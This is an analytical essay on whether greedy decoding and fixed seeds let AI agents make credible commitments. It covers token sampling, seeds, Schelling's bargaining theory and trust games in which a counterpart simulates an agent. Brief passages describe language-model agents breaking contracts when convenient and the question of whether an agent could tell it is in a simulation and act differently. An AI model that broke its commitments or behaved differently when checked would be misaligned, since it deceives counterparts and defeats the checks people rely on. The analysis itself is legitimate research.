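# Deterministic decoding and fixed seeds as commitment devices for AI agents

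## How a language model agent picks its actions, and what a commitment is

An AI agent is a language model, together with its prompt, memory and tools, that acts on someone's behalf. Its operator, the person or firm that runs it, chooses how much chance affects the output and usually leaves some in. A customer service agent that receives the same complaint twice may therefore give a refund the first time and transfer the customer to a human the second. The operator can remove chance by using what engineers call deterministic decoding, or keep it and fix in advance the seed, the number from which the random choices are generated.

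Engineers use deterministic decoding and fixed seeds for testing and for replaying failures. These settings may also matter to an agent's counterpart, the person or other agent it deals with, who may behave differently if they can predict the agent's actions. In game theory, a commitment device is an arrangement that binds one's own later action, made so that others respond to it. Whether a decoding setting can be such a device depends on how a language model arrives at an action and what a commitment needs to work.

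### From scores to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run. Decoding is the procedure that uses the logits to choose one token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the output ends.

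Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

Suppose a purchasing agent has received an offer, and only three tokens have a real prospect of coming next: "accept" with a logit of 2.0, "reject" with 1.5 and "wait" with 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87, so the probabilities come to about 57%, 35% and 8%. Other temperatures leave the ranking alone and change the gaps:

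| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 2.0 | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| reject | 1.5 | 27% | 35% | 36% |
| wait | 0 | 1% | 8% | 17% |

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, here "accept", however narrow its lead. Users know it as temperature zero. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and software treats that setting as a separate instruction to pick the highest-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal add that practical implementations break exact ties by a fixed rule rather than at random, typically by taking the token with the lowest position in the vocabulary.

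Sampling instead picks a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. In the example, "accept" covers 0 to 0.57 and "reject" covers 0.57 to 0.92, so a dart that lands at 0.70 selects "reject".

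Most systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. With p at 0.9, "accept" and "reject" together reach the threshold, so "wait" is dropped and the other two rescale to 62% and 38%. Systems discard unlikely tokens because even a small chance of picking one at each step adds up over a long text. Aboulalaâ points out that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost surely contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

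### What a seed does

The random number used to pick each token comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The seed sets the generator's starting state. If a program uses the same seed and makes the same draws in the same order, it gets the same numbers.

In practice most software for running language models, including the widely used open-source program vLLM, replaces the dart with a shortcut called the Gumbel-max method, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR*. The program draws a separate noise value for every token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and takes the token with the largest total:

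chosen token = argmax over i of ( z(i) + T · g(i) )

The noise g follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). A program can generate g by drawing U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log U).

This particular noise reproduces the softmax odds exactly, and Aboulalaâ gives the short proof. Write s(i) for z(i)/T and S for the sum of exp(s(i)) over all tokens. Token i wins if s(i) + g(i) lands at some value x and every other token's total falls below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over all x, gives

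∫ exp(s(i)) · e^(−x) · exp(−S·e^(−x)) dx = exp(s(i)) / S

which is the softmax probability of token i.

Suppose the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "accept", 0.9 for "reject" and 0.3 for "wait". At temperature 1 the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.3, so the agent rejects the offer. It will do so on every rerun with that seed, although "accept" has the higher logit and would be chosen 57% of the time across many seeds. At temperature 0.5 the same noise is halved, so the totals for "accept" and "reject" become 2.05 and 1.95, and the agent accepts. At temperature zero the noise term is zero and the formula reduces to greedy decoding.

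Sampling with a known seed is as deterministic as greedy decoding. Both take the maximum of a list of numbers, and in both the list is the same whenever the text so far is the same. Hydari and Iqbal extend this to whole outputs by induction. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt, settings and random number generator state, they compute the same probabilities and receive the same draw, so they choose the same token. Their texts and generator states then still match, so the argument applies again at the next token. Using the same seed does not guarantee the same output if the weights, prompt or settings differ.

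Noise can also carry over from one situation to another. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for generating altered versions of student essays, records the noise behind a text, changes the model's input and replays the same noise on the new logits. Applied to the purchasing agent, this technique shows how good a seller's offer must be for the agent to accept it. If the logit and noise for "reject" stay at a total of 2.4 and the noise on "accept" is 0.1, the agent accepts as soon as better terms raise the logit of "accept" above 2.3. Someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can find that point by trying offers on a copy.

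### From a token to an action

In the example, one token was the whole decision. The same was true in Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), where language models played a simple game and, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, replied with a single letter naming their move. More often, the token is part of a longer string that other software turns into an action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that writes its next step as a short structured command. The command may begin with the name of a tool for looking up an order or one for escalating the case, and the first token that differs between the two names determines which tool runs.

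Agents that reason before acting spread the decision unevenly over many tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) ranked the tokens of reasoning texts by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and found that the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total. The uncertainty was concentrated in a few tokens, mostly ones that mark a transition in the argument. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens that affect the result. They took answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, went back to each token in turn, substituted likely alternatives and let the model finish the text many times. In one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely outcome up to the 34th token, where the odds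 shifted sharply to a wrong name. Some of these shifts occurred at tokens as minor as a punctuation mark.

An agent's run is a long chain of such choices, interspersed with input from the outside world. The model writes a command, a tool executes it, the result is added to the text, and the model continues from there. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software repair tasks, with 1.88 million tool calls in total, or about 31 per run. For one agent at temperature 1, half of the pairs of runs on the same task had diverged by the fifth token.

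A pair of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues traced by hand clearly shows how much can follow from an early split. Both runs had the same bug to fix, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code generally. The first then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Both ran at temperature zero, where runs should not split. They can still do so because a server's changing load alters the rounding of the logits, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

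A counterpart who knows only the likeliest token at each step can't reliably predict a sampled run. If the likeliest token has probability 0.45 at each of seven successive steps, as in Aboulalaâ's example, only about one run in 270 picks it every time. The odds are better in a real run because most tokens are far more certain than that, but the few uncertain choices are also the ones that shape the outcome.

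### Payoffs, strategies and the use of tying one's hands

Game theory describes situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A payoff is what a player gets from an outcome, measured in money or anything else the player values. A pure strategy specifies one action for each situation, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

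Foster's experiments use a version of matching pennies, the textbook game for showing why players randomise. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. In the simplest version, Row gets $20 and Column $10 if they match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the prizes swap if they do not. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because one player would always have done better by switching. If Row always plays Top, Column will always play Right and Row will get $10. If both choose by flipping a fair coin, each expects $15 and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

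In such an equilibrium, each player's odds have to make the other player indifferent between actions, so they depend on the other player's payoffs. If Row's prize for matching on Top rises from $20 to $80, Row should still play Top half the time, but Column must now play Left only one time in eight.

Sampling tokens does not by itself make a language model play a mixed strategy of this kind. The model's probabilities come from its logits, and randomly sampled reasoning may still end in the same move. Foster ran Gemma 4, an open model from Google, at temperature 1 with reasoning on. In 65 of the 72 versions of the question that raised Row's prize for Top, the model chose Top in all 40 replies.

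In many dealings, one party, the leader, moves first, and the follower sees the move and responds. The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes this as settling the last moves first, then treating them as given while working back towards the start. A leader in matching pennies loses. In bargaining, though, the leader usually has the advantage, and the economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory to explain why.

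In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) considers a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. If the buyer merely announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000. But suppose the buyer first makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose $4,000 by paying $19,000, and he does best to refuse any price above $16,000. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house will accept that price. Schelling called this commitment. The bet gives the buyer no new options and makes some of his existing ones worse, but he never pays the forfeit, and his whole gain comes from the change in what the seller does.

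More commonly, a buyer commits without a bet by sending an agent who has authority to spend at most $16,000, at a time when nobody can raise that limit. Schelling lists this among the standard means of commitment, provided that the instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. If the other side can't see them, the device is "a needless surrender of flexibility". A commitment that seems hard to change may also be undone quietly. In the house example, the seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. Timing matters too. If firm offers are final, the first one wins, but two parties who bargain by letter may each sign one before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale.

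An AI agent is much like Schelling's messenger with fixed instructions. Its operator can decode greedily or fix a known seed, which gives up the range of actions that sampling allows. The operator can instead keep the randomness and publish a sampling procedure that states the model, prompt, temperature and source of randomness the agent will use to decide. This commits the agent to probabilities rather than to one action. But an operator can usually change a temperature or a seed as easily as set it, and the counterpart may see neither. The providers of the three commercial models in Foster's study, for example, do not disclose all of their sampling settings. Can removing or publishing the randomness of decoding still limit an agent's options, as the buyer's bet limited his, and so change how others act?

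## Being deterministic, being predictable and being committed

Greedy decoding and a fixed seed make an agent's output repeatable if the server's arithmetic is also repeatable. But repeatable output does not by itself let a counterpart predict what the agent will do, or prevent the operator from changing the agent later. A purchasing agent that answers a seller's offers can have any of the following five properties while lacking others.

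| Property | The agent has it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | the same input always produces the same output | the same offer always gets the same answer |
| Reproducible | someone can rerun the agent and get the same output | an auditor can replay last month's refusal |
| Predictable | a given counterpart can work out the action beforehand | the seller knows which offers the agent will accept |
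| Transparent | the counterpart can read the rule behind the action | the seller has read an instruction to pay at most $16,000 |
| Committed | nobody can change the rule before it matters | the operator cannot raise the limit while the seller is deciding |

Determinism and predictability depend on different information. Let x be everything that enters the computation: weights, prompt, memory, settings, seed and messages. Let K be what a particular counterpart knows and can compute. An agent is deterministic if P(action | x) equals 1 for one action. It is predictable by that counterpart if P(action | K) is close to 1 for one action. In the earlier example, the seed made the purchasing agent reject an offer on every rerun, so P(reject | x) was 1. For a seller who knew the logits but not the seed, P(reject | K) was 0.35.

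Philosophers of physics make the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all" for humans and other finite agents. A chaotic system follows exact laws, yet a difference too small to measure can change its course. Conversely, parts of the world could be highly predictable even if the laws of nature left room for chance.

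Nobody can reproduce a run of even a perfectly deterministic agent if the operator did not save the tool results that the agent read, or if the provider has withdrawn that version of the model.

A language model is only partly transparent. Its actions depend on both the prompt, which is ordinary prose, and the weights, which are numbers from which nobody can read off a rule. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language model agents made contracts and then broke them when it was convenient. Prohibiting this in the prompt made it rarer but often substantially reduced utility. A seller who has read the instruction to pay at most $16,000 still has to find out whether the model obeys it.

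The seller can find out by running a copy, without understanding why the copy acts as it does. Leskelä is doubtful about this kind of prediction in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how advanced AI systems might make credible promises to each other. She points out that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still mostly can't explain what it does. A reader of the forum version, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, replied that researchers have the worm's wiring but, as far as the reader knew, not the strengths of its connections, so they can't run a copy of it. This is a good reply for language models, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it, however opaque it is.

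Commitment concerns whether the rule stays in place. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through, but an actor can be bound even if others don't believe it is. For example, the Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that the Soviets hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, who could not be deterred by a threat they didn't know about.

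### The argument in five premises

The case for using a decoding setting as a commitment device runs as follows:

1. Fixed decoding makes the agent's action a function of its input.
2. The counterpart knows the function and the input.
3. The counterpart can compute the action before it makes its own move.
4. The operator cannot change the function, or run it again until a better answer comes out.
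5. The counterpart then responds in a way that benefits the agent, and so its operator.

If all five premises hold, the operator gains by fixing the decoding, much as Schelling's buyer gained from his bet. Greedy decoding or a fixed seed satisfies only the first. The counterpart's knowledge must come from disclosure, and computing the action takes a copy of the agent, some money and enough time. Somebody other than the operator must control the agent, or be able to penalise the operator, to rule out changes. Whether the response is a good one depends on the payoffs. In matching pennies, for example, a player whose move is known loses.

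Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out how a counterpart's ability to compute an agent's action relates to commitment. In their model, one player in an ordinary game can accept a payoff penalty to simulate the other and learn what action the other will take. If the penalty is too large, nobody simulates and the game stays as it was. If simulating earns a reward in itself, the simulator always does it, and the game becomes one of pure commitment, in which the simulated player moves first and the simulator responds. If simulating carries neither a penalty nor a reward, the effect is similar, although some further equilibria are possible.

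This result rests on two assumptions that matter for a real agent. The first is that the agent cannot tell it is in a simulation, or cannot act on that knowledge. Fixed decoding helps here, because a deterministic agent can behave differently in a test only if its input differs, such as in the date or an odd reply from a tool. The second is that the simulator learns what the agent will do in the actual game. This assumption fails if an operator can swap the agent after the test, and no decoding setting prevents a swap.

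Greedy decoding does block one crude way around the fourth premise. If an agent samples its outputs, its operator can rerun it on the same offer until it gives a convenient answer. With greedy decoding, every rerun gives the same answer, so the operator has to change something to get a different one, though changing a single word in the prompt may be enough.

### What the counterpart cannot see

If the operator fixes a seed and keeps it secret, the agent is deterministic and the operator can reproduce every run, but the agent's choices are effectively random to the seller. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, illustrate the difference with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using an internal random number generator. An opponent who can predict the generator learns the robot's exact move and wins every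 time. An opponent who can analyse everything except the generator learns only that each move has a probability of one third, which is useless. When the seed is secret, the operator is like the first opponent and the seller is like the second. The operator can also try several seeds and keep a convenient one.

A private prompt leaves a larger gap in what an outsider can predict, because it can change the probabilities of the agent's answers. Most deployed agents have a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, describes them as the main means of control for teams that build products on language models, and notes that these teams rarely publish them. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most providers of large general-purpose models keep their system prompts confidential,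 and many models are instructed to refuse to reveal them. Some companies do publish theirs, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in particular settings. A seller who knows the weights and knows that decoding is greedy, but lacks the prompt, can only compute how the same model would answer under a different prompt, and those answers may differ from the agent's.

Even the operator may not know the whole input. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) found that Antigravity, a coding agent, added a system prompt that its user could neither see nor control. An operator who builds on such a tool could in good faith publish every instruction it has written and still give an incomplete description. Memory causes a similar problem, because an agent that stores notes on past dealings has a different input for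 each seller, and that input may change from week to week.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between a principal and an agent can serve as a precommitment when the other side cannot observe it. He found that it cannot change equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. He also showed that this result depends on those conditions. The intuition carries over to a private system prompt. A seller who cannot see a buyer's $16,000 limit sets the price by what it expects buyers in general to pay, so the limit does not affect the price and only makes the buyer miss some purchases.

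### What the operator can still change

A delegate can commit its principal if its instructions are "irreversible", as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* puts it, but a prompt is very easy to reverse. On May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, and had given the same explanation for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which let outsiders read them and comment on each change but did not commit xAI to keeping them the same.

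An operator can also reword the prompt until it gets the answer it wants, before showing it to anyone. How much rewording changes the answer depends on the model and the task. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a policy that covers car accessories pays for a damaged navigation system. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example ending with "yes or no?" or "no or yes?". They took the verdict from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, so random sampling did not affect it. Slight changes in the format of a question could lead to very different conclusions, and the verdicts also varied with the family and size of the model. Some of the nine wordings contained negations, which language models are known to handle badly, so the results probably overstate the effect of ordinary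 rewording.

Two other tests counted how often a rewording changed the decision. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models compare pairs of answers using two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had three frontier models choose between two treatments and paraphrased the description of what the patient valued. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions differed from the model's usual choice, which was not significantly different from the 3% when the same text was rerun.

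These averages are less reassuring if the operator wants a particular answer, because the operator needs to find only one wording that produces it. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the decision, the chance that at least one of 20 rewordings would change it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The operator can also change the meaning of the prompt.

Whether rewording a prompt undermines a commitment depends on when the operator does it and what the operator has claimed. Schelling's buyer could choose any limit he liked before he made his bet, and the bet still bound him. Similarly, an operator who tries a hundred prompts, then locks one and shows it to the seller, has only chosen what to commit to. Rewording does undermine the commitment if it happens after the seller has acted on the old prompt. It also misleads a counterpart who thought the agent was impartial. This danger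 arises in the legal setting that Purushothama and colleagues studied, where judges had begun to ask language models what a word ordinarily means. A party with an interest in the case could present only the wording that favours it.

### Offers that the counterpart has not written yet

A purchasing agent's input includes the seller's message, so even a complete description of the agent doesn't determine what it will do until the seller writes that message. The operator can commit in advance only to a rule that gives an answer for each possible message. That is enough for a seller with a copy of the agent, who can draft an offer, test it on the copy, revise it and send the version that worked. This process is circular only if the agent is also trying to predict the seller.

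The seller must send exactly the message it tested, since a different wording is a different input. Longer negotiations are harder to test fully. If each message could take ten forms that matter, five more messages allow 100,000 different conversations, and the seller can test only some of them. The seller also cannot control some inputs, such as a rival's overnight offer.

The order of moves matters even more when the counterpart can learn only the agent's odds. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) proved that paying to learn the odds does not help in any game where the agent can respond to what the counterpart has done. A purchasing agent reads the offer before it answers, so this result applies if its draw is unpredictable. A seller who knows the seed learns the agent's exact answer to each offer, so the result does not apply.

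### Random tokens and a fixed choice

The first premise is stronger than necessary. Foster ran three open models at temperature 1, with reasoning on, in the version of matching pennies where Row has no reason to prefer either action. Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other two models did so in 1,432 and 1,438. Half of the prompts listed Top first and half listed Bottom first, so the totals were split about evenly, as they would be if the choices were random, but an opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted almost every move.

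A counterpart can exploit regularity in a model's choices even when the model's seed is not fixed. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models at rock-paper-scissors against a deterministic opponent assumed to know only the probabilities of their moves. So for the five-premise argument, it is enough that one action is nearly certain given the input, whatever the temperature.

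However, the models in Foster's experiment were not committed to anything. An operator could have reversed their choice just by listing the actions in the opposite order.

### Trusting the check and trusting what surrounds it

Leskelä separates an agent's commitment ability from its commitment mechanisms. Commitment ability is the agent's capacity to give others an accurate picture of what it will do. Commitment mechanisms are ways of binding itself more tightly, such as visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Fixed decoding mainly helps commitment ability, since it makes an accurate picture easier to obtain. She warns that even a thorough inspection may miss something, because an agent might change something relevant in its environment and then rebuild itself so that others can read it completely.

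Suppose a seller has checked a purchasing agent's weights, prompt and seed, and a trusted third party will keep all of them unchanged until Friday. The agent rejects every price above $16,000. The operator can still phone the seller and offer $17,000, send a second agent with a higher limit, or feed the first agent a false market report through one of its tools. In each case, the seller would be wrong about what would happen even though the check was sound.

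A seller therefore has to trust the check, which shows that a particular model, prompt and seed produce a particular answer, and also trust that the operator will act on that answer. Engineers can test the check, but confidence in the operator depends on contracts, reputation and knowledge of the operator's other dealings, and can never be complete. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concedes that it would be "impossibly strict" to require that no relevant context stay hidden, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs might matter.

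In a comment under that essay, one reader proposes something close to fixed decoding. The reader suggests that checking a neural network's behaviour could be enough in some situations if the agent commits beforehand to using that network, for example through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. The reader had previously thought that checking an agent was pointless, because it could later modify itself or hand over to a successor. Such a commitment supplies the fourth premise from outside the agent. The blockchain would have to control something that matters to the seller, such as the payment. If it only stores a copy of the network, the operator can still act through another channel.

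Other devices limit the effects of an agent's choices without fixing the choices themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the commitment devices that agents could use. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires an agent to supply a formal proof that each tool call respects a contract, and the call runs only if a program verifies the proof. Such an agent is committed without being deterministic or predictable, since the check applies at any sampling temperature and whether or not the seller can predict the next call. The seller still has to trust that the contract covers what it cares about and that the formal description of the tools matches how they really work.

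*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives operators a reason to hand decisions to AI agents and makes mistakes harder to correct. If the purchasing agent misreads an offer on Wednesday, an operator who is locked out until Friday cannot correct the error.

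## What a predictable agent gains when it needs to be trusted

An operator gains from a predictable agent when somebody has to trust the agent before it acts. For example, a saver who lends money to an automated investment agent can rely on little except the operator's promise, which a dishonest operator would also make. The operator could instead let the saver run a copy of the agent before lending. Kovařík and colleagues study the value of such simulations in two papers. In the 2023 paper, they assume that the run reveals the exact action the agent will take, while in the 2024 paper they assume that it reveals only the probability of each action.

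### The trust game

Both papers use a trust game between Alice, the counterpart, and Bob, the operator. In the 2024 version, Bob's agent, a "robot", asks Alice for a $100,000 loan, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. If she lends the money, the robot can either cooperate and share the profit with her or defect and steal the loan. The table gives Alice's payoff first, in thousands of dollars.

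| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Defecting never earns Bob less than cooperating, and it earns him 80 more if Alice trusts the robot. She foresees this and walks out, so both get nothing when they could have had 20 each.

### A check that reveals the exact action

Suppose that Alice can pay 2 to run the robot in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. Bob picks the robot before she decides whether to pay, and he can't see her decision. If he always sent a cooperative robot, she would save the fee and trust him blindly. If she never paid, he would send a robot that steals. In equilibrium, therefore, both have to vary what they do. Let p be the probability that Bob sends a cooperative robot and q the probability that Alice simulates it, and suppose that she trusts blindly the rest of the time.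 The expected payoffs are:

- Alice trusts blindly: 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100
- Alice simulates: 20p − 2, because she trusts a cooperative robot and walks out on a defecting one
- Bob sends a cooperative robot: 20
- Bob sends a defecting robot: 100(1 − q), because he gains only if she trusts blindly

Alice is willing to mix only if her two payoffs are equal, which gives 100p = 98, so Bob cooperates 98% of the time. Bob is willing to mix only if 100(1 − q) = 20, so Alice simulates 80% of the time. She earns 17.6 on average and he earns 20.

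Alice gets 2.4 less than the 20 she would get from a reliably honest robot. Checks account for 1.6 of the difference, and she loses the rest to defecting robots. She catches a robot defecting in 1.6% of dealings, and a robot robs her in 0.4%, or one in 250.

Bob's robot defects 2% of the time, just often enough to make the check worth its price. Alice loses 100 when she trusts blindly and the robot defects, so her expected loss from blind trust is 2, which is what the check costs. In general, the defection rate is the price of the check divided by the amount she could lose, so a check that costs 1 lowers the rate to 1%. She still simulates 80% of the time, because that figure depends only on Bob's payoffs. Alice gets the whole benefit of a cheaper check, while Bob earns 20 at any price below about 16.7. Above that price, she prefers to walk out. The 2023 paper uses a somewhat larger profit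 and a check that costs 7, so the robot defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six.

The bad outcome is still possible. If Alice expects a cooperative robot less than 10% of the time, a check that costs 2 isn't worth it, so she walks out, and Bob then has no reason to send a better robot. Bob can encourage her to check by paying for it himself, but Kovařík and colleagues (2024) doubt that he could make it free for Alice, because she would be tempted to check carelessly and keep some of the money.

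Kovařík and colleagues (2023) proved that the benefit does not depend on these particular numbers. They define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a definite action. In every such game, except when certain payoffs tie, if checking reduces the checker's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without checking. The economist Felix Várdy studied the same arrangement in 2004, but focused more on how much commitment benefits the player who makes it.

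### A check that reveals only the odds

Now suppose the robot decides by a private random draw, and Alice learns from the check only its probability of cooperating, r. If she trusts the robot, she expects 120r − 100, so she will trust it whenever r is at least 100/120, or about 83%. Bob expects 20r + 100(1 − r) = 100 − 80r from a robot she trusts. A robot that always cooperates earns him 20, while one that cooperates just often enough for Alice to trust it earns him 33.3 on average.

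Bob therefore lowers the odds that his robot cooperates. A 1% chance of theft would not stop Alice from trusting it, so a robot that cooperates 99% of the time is better for him than one that always does, and 98% is better still. At 85%, or 102/120, she would just recover her fee. He can go lower because she has already spent the fee by the time she reads the result, so it no longer affects whether trusting is worthwhile. He stops at 83%, where trusting earns her nothing on average.

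Alice can work this out too. Whichever robot Bob sends, simulating it leaves her 2 worse off than walking out, so she never does. Bob then gains by sending a robot that always defects, and she walks out as before. An exact-action check prevents this because it shows whether the robot will cooperate or defect, and Alice trusts it only if it will cooperate. Bob therefore gains nothing by making the robot slightly less likely to cooperate.

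### Trusting the robot a little

Cooperation can return if Alice has a safer way to deal with the robot. In the 2024 paper's example, she secretly registers her business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks. This partial trust pays each of them 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Her expected payoff from partial trust is 35r − 25, so full trust is at least as good only if

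120r − 100 ≥ 35r − 25, which gives r ≥ 75/85, or about 88%.

Bob now has a reason to stop shading at 88%. At that level, Alice still trusts the robot fully, and Bob expects 29.4. Just below 88%, she would switch to partial trust, and he would get 11.8. Alice expects 5.9 from the 88% robot, which is more than the check costs.

Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects, and Alice either simulates or gives partial trust without simulating. When simulating costs 2, the same indifference conditions as before imply that Bob sends the always-defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time.

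| Alice's options | The check reveals | Robots that Bob sends | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust or none | Exact action | 98% cooperative, 2% defecting | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| Full trust or none | Odds only | No reason to cooperate | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Partial trust as well | Odds only | 92% cooperate at odds of 88%, 8% always defect | 31% | 3.4 | 17.2 |

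Partial trust makes no difference when the check reveals the exact action, because Alice would earn only 9.3 from partial trust. She therefore loses much more than Bob when a robot she could predict exactly is given private randomness. Her payoff falls from 17.6 to 3.4, and his falls from 20 to 17.2.

Partial trust helps because Alice stands to gain 10 or lose 25, a better ratio than the 20 to 100 of full trust. Lending half the money would not help, because she would stand to gain 10 or lose 50, the same ratio as with the full loan. Bob could still lower his chance of repaying to 83%. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, in games with several levels of trust, a cheap check of the odds makes both players better off if some level has a better ratio than full trust and Bob's payoff from full cooperation is high enough compared with the other payoffs.

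The example also requires that the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. If it can, Bob can have it defect whenever Alice is cautious and cooperate 83% of the time when she trusts it fully. Alice then loses money by being cautious and earns nothing by trusting fully, so she has no reason to check. The 2024 theorem on robots that see Alice's move before they act generalises this strategy. Such a robot can respond harshly to every move but one, and give her no more for that move than she could have secured anyway. The theorem assumes only that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

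In other cases, learning the odds of each action is enough. This can help when Alice and Bob must agree on a joint plan as well as trust each other, and it can work better than learning the exact action if the agent has to keep a password secret.

### What follows for decoding

Neither paper studies language model decoding, so the effects described here are inferred. If Alice has the right inputs and the server computes reproducibly, she can learn the robot's exact action under greedy decoding or a known seed, but only its odds under private randomness. In the basic trust game, fixing the decoding would raise the payoffs from zero to 17.6 and 20. Fixed decoding matters most for agents that read a message before answering it, because learning only their odds does not help.

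Fixed decoding removes the shading inside a single agent, but Bob still chooses which agent to send. In the exact-action equilibrium, every robot can be deterministic, and the 2% of defections come from Bob's choice between robots. To prevent them, he would have to commit to one robot in a way that Alice could see without paying. If a third party showed her for free that he had installed a cooperative robot and couldn't replace it, she would trust it every time, and both would earn 20.

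A decoding setting also controls only the model's own sampling. Bob could write ordinary code that uses a private random number to choose between an honest prompt and a dishonest one. The model could decode greedily under either prompt, and Alice would again be unable to tell in advance whether the agent would be honest. Bob could also do this without random numbers, by instructing the agent to steal any loan whose reference number ends in 00 to 16. If his system assigns the number after Alice has run her check, she knows only that there is a 17% chance of theft.

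Fixed decoding should also make the check quicker, because one run shows what a deterministic agent will do with a given input. Alice has to run a sampling agent many times to estimate how often it cooperates, unless the decision is a single token whose probability she can read. About 200 runs would measure a cooperation rate near 85% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That is still imprecise when the thresholds that matter, 83% and 88%, are only five points apart.

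### Enforced contracts between language model agents

The theory assumes a counterpart who notices that an agent is predictable and responds optimally. The available experiments with language models do not test this directly, since none measures whether a counterpart trusts an agent more after being told that the agent's decoding is fixed. They do show how language models treat other kinds of commitment.

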